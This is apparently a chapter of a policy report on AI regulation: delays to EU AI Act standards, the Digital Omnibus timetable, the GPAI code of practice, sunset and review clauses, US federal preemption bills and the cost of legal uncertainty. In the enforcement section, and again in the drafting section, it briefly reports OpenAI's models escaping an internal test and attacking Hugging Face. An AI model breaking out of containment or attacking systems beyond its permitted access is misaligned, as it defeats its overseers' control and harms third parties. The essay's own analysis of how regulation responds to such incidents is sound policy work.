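In February 2026 the Commission said it was concerned about the delay but had no plans to write common specifications. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards failed its review. Its reason was the value of a process that reflects the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society. That is a fair point, but common specifications are not much use as a fallback if the Commission waits for the late standards before deciding whether to write them. Guidance is a weaker substitute because following it creates no presumption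 of conformity.

### One standard so far

CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard written for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard covers how a company organises its work, so a company that follows it can presume that its procedures comply, but not that its software is accurate enough.

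Most of the other standards were still drafts in July, when Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, listed them in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026).

| Subject | Last reported stage |
|---|---|
| Quality management | In the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| Risk management | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
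| Logging | Public consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| Bias | Public consultation expected in September 2026 |
| Data quality | Public consultation expected in September 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Not on the July list |

According to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, JTC 21 has published 18 documents and is developing another 35. These figures make progress look greater than it is, because the published documents include technical reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

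The standards were originally due by August 2025, according to the newsletter adamleonsmith. They were delayed partly because JTC 21 started from a request based on a bill that negotiators were still rewriting. JTC 21 also could not simply adopt an existing international standard. ISO/IEC 42001 was the obvious candidate for quality management, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable because its idea of risk was fundamentally different from the Act's. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as whatever might affect an organisation's objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people.

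In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Volunteers from many countries are slow to reach consensus even when they all know what they are measuring, and here they also had to write tests that would work for many very different products. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

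### How the high-risk dates gave way

Under the original Act, the duties for "stand-alone" high-risk systems, such as recruitment or credit-scoring software, would have begun on 2 August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices would have followed a year later. By the autumn of 2025 it was clear that companies would have no standards to follow when the first of these duties began.

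On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a sunrise clause. The parliamentary briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) explains that the duties would begin once the Commission had confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available. Companies would then have six months to comply for stand-alone systems and twelve for regulated products. Without that confirmation, the duties would begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

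Business groups disagreed about the condition. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted to link the dates to standards and guidance. Two telecoms associations asked for a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, preferred fixed dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council both rejected the condition. They made the Commission's two latest dates the fixed start dates.

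For eight months companies did not know which timetable would apply. The August 2026 date remained law until the amendment entered into force, and the negotiations could have run past that date. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* pointed out that regulators might then have pursued infringements that legislators retroactively excused. Under the Commission's version, even a company that counted on the delay would not have known its deadline, because the Commission could have started the six months at any time.

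Parliament approved the final text only on 16 June, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and the text was published on 24 July. Companies also had trouble finding out whether the high-risk rules covered them. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines on that question were still a draft in mid-June.

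Few authorities were ready to enforce the August date. By March, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission who would be their single contact point for market surveillance, a step due the previous August, according to a parliamentary briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The TIC Council, which represents independent testing companies, told Euronews that authorities could not approve assessors until those national structures existed. Without approved assessors, a company that needed an outside assessment could not have complied.

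### A conditional or a fixed start

A conditional start suits a legislature that knows what must happen before a duty applies but not when it will happen. It protects companies from a duty they have no practical way of meeting, and nobody has to guess how fast a committee will work. The drafter then has to specify who decides that the condition has been met, and on what evidence.

The Commission's proposal was loose about what evidence was needed to start the countdown to compliance. According to CADE, official guidance could have counted as an adequate tool, so the Commission could have started the countdown without any accuracy standard. Companies would have had to follow the Commission's decisions as closely as the standards.

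Companies send experts to the committee that writes the standards. If the law starts only when the standards are ready, a company that dislikes the law has a reason to delay them. Any conditional start should therefore have a backstop date, which limits what a company can gain by delaying.

With this backstop, though, the condition could only have brought the duties forward. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the tools were ready, the rules for recruitment software would have applied from 1 September, three months before the date now in force. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the date for stand-alone systems. Legislators gave companies certainty and the longest delay the Commission had offered by rejecting the condition.

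Companies may still lack standards when the fixed date arrives. The Commission cited the quality management standard 94 days after CEN and CENELEC adopted it. If an accuracy standard takes as long, CEN and CENELEC must adopt it by 30 August 2027 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December. To give companies the six months to prepare that were in the original proposal, they would have to adopt it by the end of February 2027. That looks unlikely for a draft that was not on the July list.

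If the standard is late again, the duty will begin without it unless legislators postpone the rules a second time. They could have avoided that choice by using the Omnibus to require the Commission to adopt common specifications as a fallback for any requirement that still had no cited standard by a set date, such as nine months before the duties began. Instead, the Omnibus only requires the Commission to request, "without undue delay", further standards that help companies comply with the Act and other product laws together.

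### The people left waiting

Consumer groups objected that the delay left people without protection. In *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, told Armangau that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge or consent. In the same article, the consumer organisation BEUC called the proposal deregulation almost exclusively for the benefit of big technology companies.

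Supporters of the delay can answer that discrimination and data protection law still apply, and that a duty without tests or inspectors would have protected few people anyway. This answer is strongest for 2026 and gets weaker with each month that the standards bodies and national governments take to do work that was already late.

The delay will also affect some systems after the new dates have passed. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A lender that brings in a credit-scoring system in October 2027 may never have to meet the requirements for it, though under the old date it would have had to meet them from the start. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Most software changes often, so many companies will lose the exemption soon, but until then they have a reason not to improve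 a flawed design.

The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, according to Niestadt. It made no separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature". Legislators had an official figure for the benefit to companies but no comparable figure for the effect on the people whom the old date would have protected. Postponing rules on hiring, credit and policing by sixteen months was more than a technical change, though it may still have been right because the original date had become unworkable.

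### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The duties for GPAI models stayed on schedule because they did not depend on standards. The AI Act instead required the Commission's AI Office to arrange a code of practice.

Drafting began in autumn 2024. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the working groups and published three drafts for comment. Nearly a thousand stakeholders took part, according to Uuk. Model providers also had separate workshops with the groups' chairs.

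The AI Office published the code on 10 July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline and only 23 days before the duties began. Drafting it took less than ten months, whereas the first high-risk standard appeared in the Official Journal more than three years after the Commission's first request.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models in the Act's upper tier. More than twenty companies signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

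The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was adequate, but this gives it less legal force than a harmonised standard. A signatory can cite the code as evidence that it complies with the Act, but it is not presumed to comply. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must show another adequate way of meeting them. The Commission can fine both signatories and non-signatories for breaking the Act, but it cannot fine a signatory for breaking a commitment in the code that goes further than the Act.

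The original Act also let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Omnibus replaced the paragraph containing that power with one under which the Commission monitors the codes and publishes its assessment of whether they are adequate. The code will therefore probably remain voluntary, and a company that dislikes it can decline to sign, as Meta did.

### Enforcement since August 2026

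Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines, demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the market. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Companies with models in the upper tier received extra questions about their additional duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 providers. Some letters concerned safety. Those about copyright went mainly to companies that had not joined the AI Office's voluntary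 talks or published a summary of their training data.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models gave the Commission an early test. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

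In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews article, reports that the AI Office had decided the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

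*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) both report that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, and OpenAI's models escaped during an internal test. The Commission could reply that a company that cannot contain its models in testing probably isn't managing the risks of those it already sells.

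The code expects signatories to manage risks during development as well, so it may go further than the law behind it on this point. This voluntary promise still helps, because it gives the AI Office something specific to ask about. But if OpenAI had broken only the promise, the Commission could not fine it.

By early December the Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or restricted a model under these rules. That is not surprising after four months. But the requests show that it can start from a voluntary document and then demand more, which it could not do a year earlier.

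### Who sits in the room

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and to make consultants disclose their clients.

The Commission replied, citing a questionnaire from March 2025, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That is more balanced than the complaint suggests, but the "independents" could include the consultants whose clients Corporate Europe Observatory wanted to know about. The Commission could not check because it had no record of who employed the experts. CEN and CENELEC also keep working documents within the standards bodies, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else took part or whom they work for.

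The Commission also argued that companies belong in the process because they have much of the expertise and will have to use the results. Trade unions, consumer groups, environmental groups and small businesses also have representatives. The EU pays for much of their work, including an average of €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation. But that money covers all the standards these organisations follow, from toys to machinery, and the Commission acknowledged that the length and cost of the process make it hard for them to take part.

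On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness, and made several suggestions.

The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing them. The Commission accepts this but says it applies only after a standard is cited in the Official Journal. Before then, readers may have to pay even for a draft. Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), sells the draft of the quality management standard from €149.80. The public therefore gets free access to the text only after the committee has made its choices.

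Secrecy matters much more when a committee is setting a standard for the recruitment software than when it is choosing a screw thread, because a system could meet a standard that measured only overall accuracy and still miss three times as many qualified women as men. JTC 21 is writing a separate standard on bias, but someone still has to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable, and more engineering knowledge will not settle that.

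Elected politicians have little control over this choice. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act but not a harmonised standard. Parliament or a member state can formally object after a standard is cited, but the Commission then decides whether to keep the citation. The Commission can refuse to cite a bad standard, but it says it may not interfere with the technical content if the standard follows the correct procedure and matches the law. Many different standards would match a law that requires only "appropriate" accuracy.

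The code of practice was more open, since anyone could read and criticise its drafts, but it gave companies a different kind of influence. Because signing was voluntary, the drafters had a reason to leave out anything that would make the largest developers refuse to sign. A standards committee can at least write a demanding test without asking each company whether it will use it.

If the Commission wrote everything itself, responsibility for a bad rule would be clearer, but the Commission would need many more technical staff and would probably still depend on advice from the companies. It would be better to settle questions of rights in the statute and leave measurement to JTC 21. For recruitment software, the Act could require companies to report error rates separately for men and women and to justify any difference above a stated size. JTC 21 would then decide how many applicants a test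 needs, how to check the results and which changes to a CV to try. Its experts are well qualified to answer those questions, and if their answers came late, the Act would still define the basic protection.

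## Setting an end date or a review date

A drafter who doubts that a rule will age well can write a date into the law for reviewing it. The most important part of that provision is what happens if the legislature doesn't act by then, because legislatures often don't.

### Four devices and their defaults

Suppose that from January 2027 a law requires developers to let an outside laboratory test each new frontier model for hacking ability before release.

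Under a three-year *full sunset*, the rule ends in January 2030 unless the legislature renews it, and no one is required to evaluate whether it worked. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier thinks this simple form suits emergencies such as pandemics, because people may accept sweeping powers more readily if they know when the powers will end.

A *sunset with evaluation* adds a required report before the rule's end date. For example, an agency might have to report by January 2029 how many dangerous models the tests had caught and how much the testing had cost. The legislature would then have a year to vote on renewing the rule. If it didn't vote, the rule would end even if the report was favorable.

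Ranchordás defines *experimental legislation* as a temporary rule that a legislature tries on a small scale and evaluates at the end. The testing rule might apply to half of all new models, chosen by lot, so that evaluators could compare the two halves. If the legislature does nothing afterwards, the ordinary law applies to everybody again. Of the four devices, this is the best for learning whether a rule works, because it allows a comparison, but the comparison needs large groups. If six developers each released three frontier models a year, each group would contain nine models, far too few to show an effect on rare accidents. The method fits recruitment software better because thousands of employers use such software.

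A *review clause* also requires a report, but the rule continues whether or not anyone reads it.

| Device | Does anyone have to evaluate the rule? | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Full sunset | No | The rule ends |
| Sunset with evaluation | Yes, before the end date | The rule ends |
| Experimental legislation | Yes, by comparing those inside and outside the trial | The trial ends and the ordinary law returns |
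| Review clause | Yes | The rule continues |

### The case for an end date

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that an end date lets legislators make the decision a second time with better information, which is especially useful for newly recognised risks. Capabilities that nobody has characterized can pose such risks. An end date also makes a rule easier to drop, since nobody has to assemble a majority to repeal it. This matters because, in the earlier calculation on reversibility, a rule that the legislature could drop after a year was worth passing in a case where a locked-in rule was not.

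End dates also help bills pass. An opponent who would vote against a permanent rule may accept three years of it.

Frazier adds that permanent rules outlive their purpose. American truckers must put warning triangles on the road behind a stopped lorry, which made sense when every lorry had a driver. A company running driverless lorries might have to pay someone to ride along and put out the triangles. Regulators could accept warning lights on the lorry instead, but had not approved that change when Frazier wrote. A sunset clause would have forced a decision, but amending the rule was the better fix, because if nobody had agreed on new wording before the sunset, the rule would also have lapsed for lorries with human drivers, where triangles are still useful.

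### What became of four temporary laws

Congress has often put end dates on technology and security laws.

| Law | First end date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Tax Freedom Act, 1998 | October 2001 | Lapsed twice, renewed several times, permanent since 2016 |
| Sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, 2001 | December 2005 | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006; the other two lapsed in March 2020 |
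| Chemical plant security rules, 2006 | October 2009 | Renewed repeatedly, lapsed in July 2023 |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, 2015 | September 2025 | Lapsed for six weeks, then revived for a short period |

Four well-known cases show how sunset clauses fail and, in one case, how a sunset clause helped, but they can't show how often temporary laws in general survive.

The Patriot Act is a clear example of temporary powers becoming permanent. Congress passed it six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and gave sixteen of its surveillance powers an end date to reassure doubters. It then made fourteen of them permanent at the first opportunity. Frazier describes a general pattern in which supporters win over opponents by promising a faithful review, but then the political mood changes or the review leaves out something important.

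One of the two remaining powers, Section 215, let the government demand business records. Congress renewed it in 2010 and 2011, when the public did not yet know that the National Security Agency was using it to collect the phone records of most Americans. Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013. The power was due to expire in June 2015, so its defenders needed a new law, and to get one they had to accept an end to bulk collection. The end dates had led to routine renewals until the public learned how the power was being used. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models, so an end date on an AI rule could easily lead to routine renewal too.

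The chemical plant rules show that a law can lapse even when almost nobody wants it to. They required high-risk plants to protect dangerous chemicals from terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew them, but the Senate's leaders needed unanimous consent to pass the bill quickly. One senator objected, and the rules expired that week. Two years later Congress still had not restored them.

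A useful law with an end date can become a bargaining chip in some other dispute. The 2015 cybersecurity law, which protects companies from antitrust liability when they share information about threats, lapsed on 1 October 2025 during a government shutdown. Congress revived it in November, at first only until the end of January 2026. That June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a long-term renewal was still stuck, partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency. Those objections were not mainly about whether sharing threat information works.

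AI bills face a similar risk. Eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An AI rule that needed a new vote every three years would compete with new proposals for floor time.

### Lobbying and investment

Each renewal also gives lobbyists another chance. A company that lost the argument in 2027 can try again in 2030, when the public may have stopped paying attention. The people who would have been hurt without the rule will not defend it, because nobody knows who they are. Supporters of a rule can also use a renewal, as the opponents of bulk collection did in 2015, but repeated contests favor the side with permanent staff in the capital.

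Companies invest less in complying with a rule they expect to expire. A developer facing a three-year testing duty may hire consultants for each test instead of building a permanent team. The effect is probably stronger for outside laboratories, because a laboratory set up to perform the tests may have no customers when the rule ends, while a developer will still be in business. Frazier blames much of this uncertainty on vague clauses and thinks clear criteria and well-supported evaluators would solve it. They would help, but companies still wouldn't know how the legislature will vote, even if the evaluation were perfect.

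### The three-year clause in the Great American AI Act

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a broad AI bill that would have barred states from having or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban would have ended three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

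The draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. A state therefore could not have required safety tests during training. It could still have regulated how a hospital used the finished model, and its ordinary laws on fraud or negligence would still have applied. A state law forbidding companies to offer untested models to residents would have been a harder case, because it would have regulated the offer but in effect required testing before deployment.

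According to Roll Call, Trahan's office said the clause would displace California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarking. Federal duties would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The same three-year limit applied to the draft's requirement that large developers hire licensed outside auditors. If Congress had done nothing, states would have regained their power on the same day that federal audits stopped. SB 53 would probably have become enforceable again, but it requires no audits. The summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan gives no end date for the draft's duty to publish a safety framework, so developers might then have had to comply with federal rules and those of several states at once.

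Giving the two clauses a common end date makes some sense. The industry would have wanted to renew the ban on state laws, safety groups would have wanted to renew the audits, and each side would have needed the other's votes.

Three years is too short for the audits, though. The Secretary of Commerce would have had 60 days to set up a new centre and another three months to appoint its director. The centre would then have had to write rules and license auditors. If all this had taken 18 months, auditors could have produced only three twice-yearly reports on each developer before the duty expired, and Congress would have had to decide on renewal after seeing perhaps one or two of them.

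Three years might have seemed long to the states. Three years before the draft appeared, GPT-4 had been out for three months. Brad Carson, who heads ARI, called preemption a "generational mistake" and told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. His group was already running advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it offered too little protection in return for what it took from the states. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry and labor groups as well.

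The sunset is a partial answer to Carson, because the ceiling would have lifted in about 2030. He could cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which initially barred states from taxing internet access for three years but became permanent after seventeen. That ban was popular with consumers as well as companies, so the parallel isn't exact, but it shows that a temporary federal limit on state power can become permanent.

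### A narrower clause with no end date

By the time Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER bill in July, they had narrowed the ban on state laws to cover only catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would expressly preserve state laws that protect minors, state laws on how people deploy and use AI, and states' rules for their own purchases. California's law on training data summaries would probably survive, since it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

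Representative Scott Peters credited the changes to comments from researchers, experts and civil society (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The FRONTIER bill's summary gives end dates for its emergency orders but mentions none for the new clause. The sponsors seem to have replaced the June draft's broad, temporary ban on state laws with a narrow, permanent one. That is an improvement for most state laws, but states would lose more authority over catastrophic risk. If the federal duties proved too weak in 2031, California could already act under the June draft, but under the FRONTIER bill it would have to wait for Congress.

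The sponsors could set an end date for the limits on state law but leave the developers' duties permanent. If Congress did nothing before that date, the states would regain their power and all the federal protections would remain. Developers would dislike having to ask for renewal, but they are better able than most to get Congress's attention.

### An enacted AI law that expires

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024 and was due to expire automatically after one year. It required certain businesses to tell customers when they use generative AI, and it set up a state office that runs a regulatory sandbox. In 2025 the legislature moved the end date to July 2027 and, in a separate bill, narrowed the disclosure duty.

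This is roughly how supporters hope a sunset will work. The legislators came back before the deadline and changed the rule instead of just extending it. But one year gave them little experience to learn from, and the subject was much less contentious than frontier models. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act has a general end date.

### Reviews in eight EU laws

EU legislators usually prefer review clauses to end dates. Schrepel compared eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Chips Act, on fourteen criteria. The criteria cover how regulators monitor a law's effects, what prompts a change, how the change happens, and which institutions learn from experience.

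Nearly all the laws schedule reviews, usually every three to five years. The Chips Act requires one every four years from 2026. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, has a similar cycle starting only in 2030, and the Data Act requires a single review by 2028.

Most review clauses specify little about what should prompt a change. Schrepel found defined indicators only in the Chips Act and the AI Act. The Chips Act lists figures such as private co-investment and the venture capital that start-ups receive, and a public body must report them annually. Under the AI Act, the Commission must look at national authorities' resources, the penalties they impose, the state of standards and the number of small companies entering the market. It must also consider technological developments and changing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

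Schrepel praises these indicators for turning assessment "from discretion to method", which seems too generous to the AI Act. The Act does not specify how large a technological development has to be before the Commission should propose an amendment. The Commission could carefully consider a report that models had started breaking into well-defended networks and still not propose one.

He also objects that none of the eight laws lets a national government or an independent agency start a revision. Regulators across the EU gain experience with the laws, but only the Commission can turn it into a proposal. This is a bottleneck, but it comes mostly from the EU treaties, which give the Commission almost all of the power to propose legislation. Parliament and the Council can ask for a proposal, but the Commission can refuse. An ordinary law cannot change that, but it can require the Commission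 to answer a request within a set time and give its reasons.

The Commission can use its treaty power to propose an amendment after any review. This also weakens his criticism that reviews under the Chips Act and the Cyber Resilience Act can lead only to secondary rules, because their review clauses do not authorise the Commission to propose amendments.

The AI Act does better on institutions than the other seven laws. Its AI Board can recommend changes to the list of high-risk uses and to the bans, and an advisory forum gives technical opinions.

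### The AI Act's timetable

Article 112 sets the AI Act's review dates. The 2024 text gives the Commission these main tasks:

| Subject | First due | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices and the list of high-risk uses | August 2025 | Every year |
| High-risk areas, transparency duties, supervision and governance | August 2028 | Every four years |
| The AI Office's work | August 2028 | No |
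| Voluntary codes of conduct for other AI systems | August 2028 | Every three years |
| The Act as a whole | August 2029 | Every four years |
| Enforcement | August 2031 | No |

Annual review suits the bans and the high-risk list because new uses for AI alone can make them obsolete. The rules for the most advanced models depend even more on changing technology, but apart from a report on energy efficiency, their first scheduled review is the general one in August 2029, four years after they began to apply. The Commission can update the compute threshold before then, but changing the duties themselves takes legislation.

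The later dates also fit badly with the postponed high-risk rules. On this timetable, the first four-yearly report is due eight months after the duties for stand-alone systems begin and on the same day the duties for regulated products begin, so the Commission will have almost no experience of either to report.

### How the EU added a ban

The new ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse material shows how a revision happened in practice.

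In September 2023, families in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that local boys had used an app to make fake nude pictures of more than twenty schoolgirls. The case was reported worldwide while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. A juvenile court later put fifteen children on probation under existing law, but the Act, adopted in summer 2024, left it legal to sell the app.

The Commission's first annual assessment of the bans was due in August 2025. Three months later, it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which contained no new ban. Around the turn of the year, users of X used its chatbot, Grok, to produce large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women, and some of children. Parliament and the Council then wrote a ban into the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 and gave companies until 2 December to comply.

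| From | To entry into force | To the compliance date |
|---|---|---|
| Almendralejo, September 2023 | 34 months | More than 38 months |
| Grok, early January 2026 | Under 7 months | 11 months |

Parliament and the Council could act within seven months, which is very fast for the EU, because the Omnibus was already going through the institutions for a different reason. The annual review contributed little to that speed. If Grok's pictures had appeared a year later, legislators would probably have needed a separate bill, which the Commission would have had to propose.

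The episode lends some support to sunsets. If a law expires every few years, legislators need a bill to renew it, and they can add something urgent to that bill. But if the eight existing bans had expired in 2026 and legislators had done nothing, those bans would have lapsed and nudification apps would have stayed legal. Without new legislation, an end date can improve a law only by removing rules that have become unnecessary, and laws on new capabilities often fail because they leave something out.

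Frequent bills also give others a chance to seek further changes to the law. The Omnibus that banned nudification apps, for example, also postponed the rules on recruitment and credit-scoring software.

### Drafting the clause

A rule's term should be long enough for it to take effect, produce evidence and go through the legislature again. An audit duty might need five years: 18 months to begin, two years of reports, six months for an evaluation and a year for the vote. Emergency powers can have much shorter terms because they take effect immediately. American drafters should avoid an end date that coincides with a government funding deadline, when unrelated disputes are most likely to block a renewal.

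The economist Joseph Aldy, whom Frazier quotes, recommended that agencies, when they issue an important rule, state how they will reassess it. For the hacking test, the law could base the reassessment on how many dangerous models the laboratories caught, how many they missed and how long they delayed releases. Some of these measures will turn out to be the wrong ones because the technology is poorly understood, so the law should also require a review after certain events, such as a model breaking out of a test and into another company's network. The attack on Hugging Face would then have started a review within weeks, regardless of the scheduled review date.

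**Evaluator.** Frazier suggests that the growing number of university centres on AI law could assess these laws. The centres would be cheaper and more independent than the regulator, but they cannot normally see confidential reports. The June draft would have exempted the audits from freedom of information requests, so outside scholars would have had to judge the audit duty without reading most of the evidence. A public audit body with a legal right to see the documents is a better choice. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would already give such a body a narrower task. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the market for outside verifiers and their independence from the AI industry. Congress could widen that report to cover whether the verifiers' assessments had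 made any model safer.

Someone also has to act on the evaluation. Frazier reports that nine federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006, and very few changes followed. A 2014 study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that they had revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time. He takes the second figure as a sign that legislators' statutes probably need correction too. That figure may partly reflect which rules the agencies chose to review, since officials have good reason to start with rules they already want to change. But the contrast between the two findings suggests that the same kind of review duty can lead to far more amendments under one administration than under another.

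To choose the default, the drafter should ask who would suffer if the legislature did nothing. A power to shut down a company's model should expire, because the government can ask for it again. A duty to report serious incidents should continue, because it costs little and the public would lose information if it lapsed. An expensive duty can be reduced instead of ended. For example, if the legislature had not voted by January 2030, developers might no longer need an outside laboratory but would still have to run the hacking test themselves and publish the result. The default can also be automatic renewal, as with the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts.

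Congress can make a lapse less likely by writing a fast procedure into the law, with a committee deadline, limited debate and a required vote in both houses. This is not a guarantee, because either house can later change its own rules. It would still have helped the chemical plant rules, which expired because the Senate never voted on extending them, although 409 House members had voted to do so.

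## Estimating the cost of legal uncertainty

A movable threshold, a late standard or an end date can leave a company unsure what it will have to do. That uncertainty has a cost separate from the cost of complying. If a law clearly requires a $50,000 test from 1 March, the company knows what compliance will cost. Uncertainty adds to that cost when the company buys legal advice, does work that turns out to be useless, rushes work it could have planned, or holds back a product it could have sold. Most research measures the two costs together, so a drafter cannot use it to estimate how much clearer wording would save.

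### Five things a company may not know

An employer in Colorado that uses software to rank job applicants may not know whether the state's new law on automated decisions, which applies from 1 January 2027, covers its software. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software only if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. In October 2026 the state's Department of Law proposed to presume such influence when the decision-maker had reviewed the output and it matched the decision. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the presumption would also cover a recruiter who reached the same conclusion independently. The employer could rebut the presumption, but only if it had kept evidence. It can estimate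 this part of the cost of uncertainty by working out what it would lose by complying unnecessarily and by wrongly assuming it was exempt, and weighting each loss by its likelihood.

An employer that knows the law covers it may still not know what compliance requires. The statute mentions "types, categories, and sources" of personal data. The draft rules would require employers to name each source, including data brokers further up the supply chain. Listing categories might take an afternoon, while tracing every broker in a vendor's supply chain could take months. The difference in compliance costs between the least and most demanding plausible readings is a rough measure of this uncertainty.

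An uncertain start date makes the employer choose between hiring people too early and hiring them in a rush. The cost of enforcement is harder to estimate. Colorado's consumer protection act allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation and counts each affected consumer separately, so failing to notify 1,000 applicants could cost up to $20 million. The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but as Crenshaw points out, that statement is not binding. The law may also be repealed, and the employer can estimate the cost of that risk by multiplying the spending that repeal would make useless by the chance of repeal.

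These costs can't simply be added together, because the other four kinds of uncertainty cost the employer money only if the law covers it. If it has a 30% chance of being covered, and they would cost it $100,000 if it were, their expected cost is $30,000. Clarifying who is covered is therefore often the cheapest way for a drafter to reduce these costs, because companies outside the law can then ignore the other questions.

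| Tool | Am I covered? | What must I do? | From when? | How will officials enforce it? | Will it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold in the statute | Lowers | – | Lowers | – | Raises as the figure ages |
| Capability trigger | Raises until testing | – | Raises | – | Lowers |
| Delegated act or agency rule | Raises if it can change the scope | Lowers once adopted | Raises until adopted | – | Raises |
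| Harmonised standard | – | Lowers once cited | Raises if duties wait for it | Lowers | – |
| Code of practice | – | Lowers | – | Lowers for signatories | – |
| Regulatory sandbox | Lowers for participants | Lowers for participants | – | Lowers for participants | – |
| Sunrise clause | – | Lowers if it waits for guidance | Raises | Lowers if it waits for a staffed regulator | – |
| Sunset clause | – | – | – | – | Raises |
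| Review clause | – | – | – | – | Raises slightly |

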